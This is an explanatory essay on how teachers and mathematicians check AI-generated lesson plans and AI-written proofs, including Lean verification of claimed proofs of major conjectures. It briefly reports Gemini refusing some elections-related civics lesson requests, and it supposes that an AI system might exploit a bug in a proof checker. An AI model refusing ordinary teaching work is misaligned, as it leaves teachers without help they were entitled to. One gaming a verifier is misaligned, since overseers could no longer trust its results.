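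Teachers wrote some plans mainly because the authorities require them to file lesson plans. Preparing one used to take 45 to 90 minutes, but with the tool most teachers needed less than 15. Some officials still enforced a rule from before the tool that plans be handwritten, because they believed that copying a plan out made teachers think about it. Copying may help a little against automation bias, but people can do it without thinking, and it uses up much of the time saved.

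The larger problem was that when teachers corrected a plan, the change applied only to their own copy. If a thousand teachers used a plan with a wrong quiz answer, each of them would have to find the mistake separately. Teachers also rated about 15% of plans as needing improvement or not good enough, ten times the share they edited. Many teachers said they wanted to share activities that had worked in their classrooms, and Dennison and colleagues recommend, but did not test, a system in which one person's correction benefits all later users.

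### A slant that shows only across many plans

Some faults are hard to see in a single lesson plan. In August 2024, Trust and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for two lesson plans on each of the 53 topics in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. Gemini refused some requests, mostly about elections and politics, which left 310 plans with 2,230 activities. The researchers used Bloom's taxonomy to classify each activity by the kind of thinking it required. The taxonomy has three lower levels (remembering, understanding and applying) and three higher levels (analysing, evaluating and creating).

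About 90% of the activities were at the lower levels, and 45% required only remembering. Just 6% included specific multicultural content, such as the experiences of a marginalised group. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference.

A teacher with one plan could easily miss this. The average plan had about seven activities. If 10% of activities involve higher-order thinking and they are spread at random across plans, 1 − 0.9^7 = 52% of seven-activity plans contain at least one. About half of teachers would see some higher-order work in their plan, and the rest could assume theirs was an exception. Fifteen of Gemini's plans also had pupils "create their own hypothetical scenario", and these made up about a quarter of its activities at the highest level. The activity may look imaginative to a teacher who sees only one plan, but the repetition across plans makes it look like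 a template.

Something similar happened in Karnataka, where some curators thought that treasure hunts and matching exercises came up too often. Teachers generally didn't mind. Curators probably noticed more because they read many more plans. (The designers had partly caused the repetition by asking for activities that needed no equipment.)

The 90% figure overstates the problem because it includes the "applying" level, which included mock protests and debates that many teachers would consider demanding. Without that level, the share falls to 66%. Trust and colleagues also had no teacher-written plans for comparison, and they cite evidence that new teachers often set undemanding objectives and that civics materials on Teachers Pay Teachers also present a narrow view of citizenship. The chatbots may have reproduced a slant that was already common. Newer models may do better, but the method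 would still be useful. A department could do a smaller version by counting the kinds of task pupils have to do in each of a term's plans.

The researchers did not check the plans for factual errors. Two of them did the coding and the other two checked it for mistakes, so the coders' agreement did not come from fully independent reviews.

### A blind panel of science teachers

Teachers who know that an AI helped write a worksheet may judge it more harshly, or more generously if they like AI. The English trial avoided this bias by using a panel that didn't know how the resources had been made. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) report the results under the same title as the study plan. The Education Endowment Foundation and another charity paid for the trial, which involved 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 at 68 schools. For ten weeks, teachers at half the schools used ChatGPT to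 prepare lessons and the others avoided generative AI.

In the second five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, compared with 81.5 for the others. A panel of experienced science teachers found no evidence of a difference in quality. The plan was for five panel members to rank 40 resources from best to worst. Poet and Aston write in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the panel didn't know the purpose of the project.

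This comparison is fairer than one between a raw AI draft and a teacher's work, because the panel saw what teachers had decided to use. But it could easily have missed a real difference. Even with all 40 resources split equally between the two groups, a ranking could reliably detect only a large gap, roughly one in which a resource from the better group ranks above one from the other group three times out of four. The researchers received fewer resources than they had hoped, and teachers chose which ones to send, so they probably sent their best.

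Teachers also used ChatGPT for only about a third of their lessons, and usually for one or two activities within a lesson. The result is therefore encouraging for modest use by specialist teachers, but it provides little evidence about plans that an AI writes from start to finish. A ranking also doesn't count errors, so a lively worksheet with one wrong fact could rank above a dull but accurate one.

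### Do tutors catch more than lay people?

In *AI Knows Best*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge messages in which a tutor praised a pupil for solving a mathematics problem. Good praise had to be specific and credit the pupil's effort, so "good job" was not enough. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers. After short training, each participant judged 20 messages without AI and 20 with each of four ways of displaying an AI's verdict. The AI was wrong about four messages in each set of 20.

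The table gives the share of judgments that participants got wrong on the messages that the AI misjudged:

| What participants saw | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| AI's verdict | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| Verdict and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Verdict, highlights and reasons | 71.8% | 83.9% |

Tutors followed wrong verdicts less often than lay people did, and the difference was statistically significant for every display except written reasons alone. But the AI's verdict shown alone still raised tutors' error rate on these messages by about 14 percentage points, compared with 22 for lay people. The first row shows that people without AI got about half of these messages wrong, so the messages were hard to begin with.

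The tutors' advantage seems to have come from general scepticism. When shown only the AI's verdict, they rejected 34.0% of wrong verdicts and 20.6% of right ones, compared with 24.5% and 13.4% for lay people. A measure called d′ shows how well people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they object. I calculate from these averages that it is about 0.4 for both groups, where 0 means they can't tell the two apart at all. Tutors objected more often but were no better at choosing when to object. Because most of the AI's verdicts were right, they ended up less accurate overall (70.3%, compared with 74.2% for lay people and 80% for the AI alone).

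The tutors may not have been experts. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI they were no more accurate than the lay people. Experienced teachers judging work in their own subject might do much better.

Chen and colleagues tested people one at a time, but their figures show what could go wrong in a group. Suppose three tutors see the AI's verdict, judge separately and take a majority vote, and their errors are independent. When the AI is right, the majority is wrong 11% of the time, compared with 20.6% for one tutor. When the AI is wrong, the majority is wrong 73% of the time, compared with 66%. Overall accuracy rises to about 77%, but the group misses more of the AI's mistakes than one tutor would, because a majority vote makes errors more likely when each person is wrong more than half the time.

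The tutors could instead recheck the AI's verdict whenever anyone objects. They would then recheck 71% of its wrong verdicts, but also half of its right ones. The extra checking might be worthwhile for an exam paper, but hardly for every message of praise.

### Sharing is not checking

None of these studies tested whether a network of teachers catches more AI errors than a teacher working alone. They show that teachers share a great deal, but sharing can spread errors as easily as corrections.

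An error in a shared plan can go unreported even when many teachers use the plan. Suppose each teacher has a 20% chance of noticing a particular error, and those who notice it report it 5% of the time. Each use then has a 1% chance of producing a report. If 30 teachers use the plan, somebody will almost certainly notice the error, but there is only a 26% chance that anybody will report it. On average, the first report would come after about 100 uses, or after about ten if half of those who noticed the error reported it. Making errors easy to report, and sending corrections to everyone who has the plan, could therefore do more good than recruiting more users.

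Advice to schools has so far mostly been about using AI well. Leader magazine (2025) recommends that teams share tips, since few teachers in the English trial tried refining their prompts. Poet and Aston found that sharing good prompts saved time. A department could also share warnings about recurring errors, such as a chatbot marking the wrong quiz answer as correct, much as Wikipedia's editors share signs of AI writing.

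Researchers could test whether peer checking works by planting errors in AI-written lesson plans and comparing whole departments with individual teachers. They should include teachers working outside their own subject. In the trial in England, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time with ChatGPT, but Poet and Aston point out that checking its output may be more work for them. A colleague who knows the subject would probably help these teachers most.

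## AI-written proofs checked by mathematicians

A mathematical proof leaves less room for disagreement than a lesson plan, which teachers can disagree about even after a class has tried it. Each step in a proof either follows from earlier ones or leaves a gap, and a computer can now check for gaps. Proofs should therefore be the easiest kind of AI-generated work to check, but in late 2026 AI systems were producing them much faster than mathematicians could read them, and a computer can't answer every question mathematicians have about a proof.

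A journal normally sends a proof to one or more specialists, called referees. They look for mistakes and judge whether the result is new and interesting and whether the paper credits earlier work. Referees seldom verify every line. They concentrate on the steps that look doubtful, so they can miss a mistake in a routine calculation. Other mathematicians then build on published results that they haven't checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this dependence a "trust bottleneck".

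### What Lean checks

Lean, a program introduced in 2013, removes much of the need for that trust. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, which mathematicians call formalising it. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions of mathematics and the steps before it. Other programs can check the same proof separately, as Lean's creator points out in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026). Most formal proofs also draw on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked.

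Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, whereas a formal proof covers every case. If somebody proves in Lean that all even numbers have some property, there are no even numbers left to test.

But the kernel only checks the proof against the formal statement of the theorem. A person has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended theorem.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

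Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from Xena, a blog about Lean by Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, looks right but does not exclude zero. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean, and repeated failure would eventually lead people to check the wording. A mistake that makes the statement true but far too easy to prove is more dangerous.

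Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example of this on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For an even number n, somebody therefore has to find primes p and q with

p + q = n.

It seems equivalent to write

(p + q) − n = 0.

But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. In Lean, 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the second condition for every even n from 6 up, including 20. Karazoupis's misleading version of the conjecture works essentially this way, and its proof needs only this pair of primes.

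The proof passed six separate kernel checks because it is valid, but it proves the wrong statement. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 gave the correct sum for only one of them, 6. A seventh checker would have accepted the proof too, because every checker starts from the same statement. A person who tried n = 20 by hand would see the problem immediately.

Some statements are much longer. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. Axiom, an AI company, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions needed to understand what Axiom's system proved. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of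 the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional entries.

Buzzard considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable for mistakes such as leaving a group off the formal list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would become easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

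### Seventeen million lines in a day

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

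The next day, mathematicians and programmers who work on Lean certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did it without reading the 17 million lines. They used four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

They first checked the statement, which was easy because Mathlib already contained one that experts had vetted. Dozens of people then compiled the code, which means having Lean process all of it, and got the same exported proof. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to one with 500 gigabytes of memory.

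The community also had to make sure that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not something that only looked like it. They put the statement in a separate file and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools. Finally, they ran the exported proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, because Lean's kernel has had a bug that could let a false proof through, and an AI system might exploit another. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

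Using several checkers helps because programs written separately are less likely to have the same bug. Littlewood and colleagues gave the same reason for combining different methods of finding software faults. The results are also easy to compare, since anyone can rerun a compilation and see whether they get the same file, whereas a referee who approves a paper leaves little evidence of how carefully they read it.

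### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most AI-written mathematics has not had this much attention. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee who read only one of the other two and took the construction as given could easily have approved it.

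Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step in a complete formal proof.

It is less clear who found the flaw. OpenAI's announcement explains it but doesn't credit anyone with finding it, judging by the summary in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomes mathematicians' scrutiny and corrects errors as they come up. The withdrawals could therefore show that outside readers work quickly, or that OpenAI was still checking its own manuscripts after releasing them.

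OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. In all, it revised or withdrew 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within a few days. This figure is weak evidence of the true number of errors, since nobody could have read most of the manuscripts closely by then.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena, although its count of 290 theorems is closer to 40%. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's own figure as 42%. In around 38 of the 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which leaves roughly 250 papers whose main theorem had a formal version. One of those 38 or so manuscripts contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code always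 covered the main result.

As of mid-November, nobody had systematically checked these papers against Buzzard's four questions. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures, and anyone with Lean and a large enough computer could run most of the checks. The other 470 or so papers need much more work, because either somebody has to formalise the main theorem and its proof or specialists have to read the argument line by line.

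If two referees each spent a 40-hour week on every manuscript, reviewing all 470 would take 940 weeks, or about 20 years of full-time work. The total could be lower, because several manuscripts may deal with the same problem, or much higher if the arguments are badly written, which they may well be. A blog post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, describes most or all of the papers as hard to read even for experts.

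Other people have to find most of the time needed to check OpenAI's manuscripts. In a statement on 7 October, the Human Mathematics Association, a group of professional mathematicians, said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, shared the statement, according to 金融界. The maintainers of curl made a similar complaint, though most of what they received in 2025 was worthless, while many of OpenAI's manuscripts are major results.

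### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI asked specialists to review one of its later proofs before making it public. The proof concerned Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used the theory for decades, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's AI proved this in Lean in October 2026, and five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross reviewed the result. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the related Millennium Prize problem.

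The committee accepted the proof in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer had settled whether the proof was valid, so the hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues say they compared the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the written explanation.

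The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its result was "a bit too weak" because it did not guarantee that the theory constructed in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. This problem was much milder than the false Goldbach theorem, because OpenAI's construction was right and only the theorem describing it was too weak. But proof checkers would not have detected the problem, however many were used, and probably few mathematicians outside the field would have noticed it.

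Many people criticised the committee for keeping the proof materials private while it worked. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because it lets people see a proof together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they concluded that a group like theirs should not set such a policy for itself. On 25 November they released all the OpenAI material they still held, marked as unassessed, and asked the physics community to discuss the rules.

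Secrecy keeps out readers who might find a problem. The Riemann proof was public from the start, so dozens of people could check it in a day, but they already had a trusted statement to compare it with. For Yang–Mills, most extra volunteers could only have rerun the part the computer had settled, so a delay of a week or two would probably have done little harm.

### Credit and significance

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. A Lean proof must identify the earlier results it uses, but not who discovered them or who first thought of the argument.

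OpenAI had already faced complaints in August over an earlier set of results, mainly about credit rather than correctness. The company replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates to the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). The mathematician Fournier-Facio told the magazine that a company taking part in high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else.

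Credit also helps people check a proof. A referee can use a citation to learn where an idea came from, who understands its weak points and which parts of the paper are new. Without it, the referee has to work this out alone and may overpraise an old method or check a new one too lightly.

Lean also cannot be used to judge whether a theorem matters, since its kernel checks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. One mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) said that OpenAI's October work would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. That judgment requires knowing what other mathematicians had tried and what the result might lead to. Mathematicians can also identify the limits of an impressive result. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, covers only half of the Millennium Prize problem, which also asks for proof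 of a "mass gap", a minimum energy for the theory's particles.

Some companies leave it to journal referees to judge whether an AI-written proof is new and worth publishing. Axiom's system produces proofs in Lean, human mathematicians write explanations to accompany them, and peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of the resulting papers, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Because Lean checks the proof's logic, referees can spend less time looking for sign errors and more on the result's novelty and importance.

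### Checking by proving it again

Mathematicians also check a result by trying to prove it themselves. One example concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task is to decide whether n variables, each either true or false, can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every choice of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods are faster, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero.

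OpenAI's models proved this false (Moon, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, October 2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Lean had already settled whether the original proof was valid, but the new ones were still useful as a check. Someone who writes a new proof starts from their own understanding of 3-SAT, so they would probably notice if the formal statement described an easier problem. A simpler proof is also easier to read. A new proof gives the theorem separate support, which a referee's approval does not. But someone who borrows a step from the original could repeat a mistake in it, as happened in the two manuscripts that relied on OpenAI's faulty construction.

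Proving a result again can also produce new mathematics. When OpenAI sent Will Sawin its AI's disproof of a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, he spent the weekend thinking about it and then wrote a paper that improved on it (Gizmodo, *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*). Such work depends on someone becoming absorbed in the problem, and few of the 722 manuscripts are likely to attract such a reader.

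### Whether readers can keep up

Faster computers can check more proofs without giving mathematicians more time to understand them. According to Torres, Tao ranks AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are, with a readable paper at one end and the Riemann proof, which exists only in Lean, at the other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to work out the ideas in that proof. Until then, mathematicians can safely use the theorem but can't easily apply the proof's methods to other problems.

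A paper that accompanies a Lean proof may not explain that proof. Torres cites a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with the accompanying Lean proof and found that the two did not correspond. A successful Lean check therefore does not show that the written argument is sound, and readers could learn a faulty method from a paper whose theorem is true.

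Formalising more mathematics would leave mathematicians with fewer proofs to read. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage. Definitions are an obvious place where it could. If thousands of later theorems use an AI-written definition that nobody has read, a mistake in it changes what all of them mean, even though every proof still passes the computer's check.

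AI can help people check proofs as well as write them. On the day that Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Those reports need checking too, but examining one suspicious step is much quicker than searching 940 pages for it.

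According to the blog post quoted by theHigherGeometer, the blogger's colleague asked Claude to rewrite one of OpenAI's papers more clearly and got a better version. This could save readers a lot of time. But the rewrite is also AI-generated, so somebody still has to check that its argument is correct.
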